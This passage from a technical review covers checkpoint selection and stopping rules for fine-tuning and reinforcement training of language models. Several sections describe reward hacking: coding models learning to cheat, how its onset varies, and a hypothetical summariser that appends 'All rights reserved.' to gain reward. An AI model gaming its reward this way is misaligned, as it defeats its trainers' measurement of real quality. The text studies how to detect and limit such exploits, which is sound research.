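### The best-looking checkpoint is partly lucky

Keeping the highest-scoring checkpoint also introduces the selection effect that Afrin and Shihab bounded for automated judges, because its score is partly luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise. The highest of the ten scores will be, on average, 1.5 standard deviations of the noise above the true value. The figure is 0.85 for three checkpoints and about 2 for thirty.

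*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how the option that looks best in a business decision tends to turn out worse than expected. The same problem can arise with checkpoints, and the remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of data and measure its quality on another, as Wang and colleagues did in the readability project.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the size of this effect in practice. They used 75 completed runs of supervised fine-tuning, mostly on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. For each run, they split the test questions in half at random, chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this with 200 different splits. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points better than the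 final one on the questions used for choosing, but only 0.05 points better on the other half, which is within the range of chance.

In a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints were 3.5 points apart on the full test set. But with a few hundred questions, the team could not reliably identify one that was better than the last.

Chang and colleagues also tested choosing checkpoints on separate validation questions, which is closer to normal practice. Increasing the number of validation questions from 32 to about 310 improved the accuracy of the chosen checkpoint by 0.32 points. Choosing by accuracy also beat choosing by validation loss by 0.71 points. But the chosen checkpoint was only 0.01 points better than the final one, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35, so the method showed no clear gain over simply keeping the last checkpoint.

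A follow-up on common-sense questions showed the same pattern. The team fixed the procedure before training 12 new runs and each choice of checkpoint before looking at the test results, so it could not adjust the method to suit the data.

Supervised fine-tuning offers no reward to exploit, so the final checkpoint is seldom much worse than the others. In an over-optimised run, the final checkpoint can be far worse, and even a noisy score should help to avoid it. The result from Chang and colleagues applies best to choosing among checkpoints near the peak, where true differences are small. Choosing precisely there brings little benefit, and the selected checkpoint's measured score will overstate its true quality.

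### Choosing from the training log

Evaluating every checkpoint takes time and suitable data. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids these requirements by using only numbers the training program has already produced. The method focuses on the questions the model was least certain about.

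During training, the model writes eight answers to each question, and the program records their rewards and the probability of every token. The uncertainty of an answer a with T tokens to a question s is

$$U(a) \;=\; -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p\left(a_t \mid a_{<t},\, s\right)$$

which is high when the model gave its own words a low probability. An average token probability of 90% (taking the geometric average) gives an uncertainty of 0.11, and one of 50% gives 0.69. To score a checkpoint, the program takes all questions from the preceding 100 training steps, averages the uncertainty over each question's eight answers, and picks out the most uncertain few per cent. The checkpoint's score is the average reward on those questions. The reasoning behind this is that easy questions earn high rewards at every checkpoint, so the hard ones show the differences more clearly.

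The team trained three models of about a billion parameters or fewer on three sets of mathematical problems, with ten checkpoints per run. They tested the chosen checkpoints on four other collections, giving 12 comparisons for each training set. The rival methods picked the checkpoint with the highest average training reward, the one with the highest validation reward, the last one, or one chosen using the training questions with the highest rewards. The team's method was best, or tied for best, in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12 comparisons, against 4, 2 and 3 for the closest rival.

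However, the team chose the percentage of questions to use by checking which value gave the best accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four test collections. In the published averages, the method scored highest or tied for highest in eight of nine comparisons on MATH-500, but in only 13 of 27 on the other collections. That is still more than chance would predict with five methods. But the differences were often small compared with the variation across the three seeds, and the largest gains came on AMC 2023, which has only 50 problems.

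Nguyen and colleagues rewarded correct mathematical answers and did not test the method against over-optimisation. The method's score is an average of the training reward, so an exploit that works on hard questions would raise it. For example, if a summariser raised its reward by appending "All rights reserved." to its summaries of the most difficult abstracts, the method would favour the checkpoint with the exploit.

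### Comparing the pace of two rewards

A held-out score may also lag behind the training reward without falling. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, suggest measuring the lag as a ratio. They model each reward as approaching a final level R∞ at a steady rate:

$$R(t) \;=\; R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

R₀ is the starting reward and λ is the rate. Plotting −ln(R∞ − R) against training steps then gives a straight line with slope λ. The team estimates this slope for the training and held-out rewards and divides one by the other:

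$$\rho \;=\; \frac{\lambda_{\text{held-out}}}{|\lambda_{\text{training}}|}$$

If the training reward halves its distance from its final level every 100 steps and the held-out reward takes 200 steps to do the same, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means the two rewards approach their final levels at similar rates. The team treats a ratio near zero as a sign of reward hacking. When the held-out reward falls, the ratio is negative.

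They calculated the ratio for three models trained on school mathematics, with groups of 4 or 16 answers per question and two random seeds. With groups of 4, two of the models had ratios below 1 throughout training. The healthiest run used a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of 16, and its ratio stayed near 1 for the middle 80% of training.

This would be hard to use as an alarm. Each estimate uses a window covering 45% of the run's evaluation steps, so a sudden change shows up slowly. The calculation also needs the final level R∞, which the team obtained by fitting the completed curve. Late in training, the training reward hardly changes, so dividing by a number close to zero produces meaningless jumps in the ratio. Ghosh and colleagues warn about these late spikes and do not test a stopping rule.

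The held-out and training rewards in these runs come from the same answer check. A low ratio therefore suggests ordinary overfitting, but an exploit that works equally well on new questions would leave the ratio near 1. Any validation split that reuses the proxy has this weakness.

### Why a fixed stopping step is risky

If a few pilot runs all go wrong at about the same step, the simplest rule is to stop later runs shortly before it. The coding experiments by Deng and colleagues suggest that this step is not very stable. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times in each of eight set-ups, changing only the random seed between runs of the same set-up, and recorded the onset, the point at which cheating reached half of the outputs.

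For each set-up, the study split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and compared their median onsets. One group's median differed from the other's by 23.5% on average. The largest average difference, 44.5%, was in the set-up that began with the problems least prone to cheating. In another set-up it was zero, possibly because most runs never reached the onset and the study recorded their last step instead. Single runs are likely to vary more than these medians of five.

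Small changes to the set-up also moved the onset. It tended to come earlier when the model wrote more answers per problem or was given the easy problems first. The starting rate of cheating was a poor predictor of the onset, since a model that cheated more at first could take longer to reach it. A stopping step chosen for one set-up may therefore be wrong for another.

The SimHack simulator predicted the median onset of cheating with an average error of 11.3%, about half the error of five real runs. It learned how cheating spreads by using ten runs of a much smaller model, and needed only sample outputs from the larger model before training. The team then used it to help choose four orderings of the training problems, which in real runs delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings. But the simulator needs reference runs with every output labelled as cheating or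 not, and a researcher with those labels could already watch for cheating directly.

An error of 23.5% matters more when quality falls abruptly. On the smooth curves that Gao and colleagues measured with a gold reward model, stopping 23.5% too early or too late would lose only about 3% of the best gain. If quality collapses within a few dozen steps, stopping too late could lose most of the gain. A cautious researcher could stop at the step by which only a fifth of the pilot runs had gone wrong, instead of at the median, and accept losing some improvement in the other runs.

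### How to test a spread alarm fairly

Nobody has yet compared a growing spread across sentences with these simpler rules on the same runs. Prechelt's experiment is a good model for this comparison. Every run should continue to its planned end, with checkpoints saved at regular intervals, even after the model has started to get worse. A program can then work out where each rule would have stopped, so there is no need to train separate models for each rule.

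The runs should include several rewards and many random seeds. Some should use a reward without a known exploit, since false alarms can occur only in runs that stay healthy. If a rule raises no false alarm in n healthy runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 10% for thirty runs and 5% for sixty. Sixty runs are practical for small models. The coding runs of Deng and colleagues each took about 13 hours of A100 time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and about 49 hours for one with 4 billion, so sixty would take roughly 800 or 2,900 hours.

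The researchers would set each threshold on pilot runs and publish it before the main runs begin. They would also have to say whether they calculate the spread within each summary or across all sentences, and how they correct for sentence length. Every part of a combined rule, such as the three-part alarm that Wang tested on household tasks, needs a fixed threshold.

Subject experts would then rate each checkpoint's summaries of the same abstracts without knowing which checkpoint produced them. They need instructions on how to rate a useless closing phrase. The readability team's annotators accepted such phrases, and under that rubric the spread alarm might appear to be false.

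The ratings make three comparisons possible. Lead time is the number of steps between an alarm and the first checkpoint whose average rating is below the peak by a margin chosen in advance. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs in which the alarm goes off. The quality lost is the difference in rating between the best checkpoint and the one the rule keeps. Because the best checkpoint's rating may be partly due to luck, the researchers should identify that checkpoint using half of the abstracts and measure the loss on the other half.

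The rules compared with the spread should include keeping the last checkpoint, stopping at a fixed step, stopping after two falls in an automatic score such as BERTScore, and stopping when ARI suddenly improves. The spread is easier to obtain than any measure that needs reference texts or human ratings, because a program can calculate it from outputs that training already produces. Stopping by the spread could therefore be worthwhile even if it lost slightly more quality than rules that use those measures. This advantage does not apply to ARI, which is just as easy to calculate.
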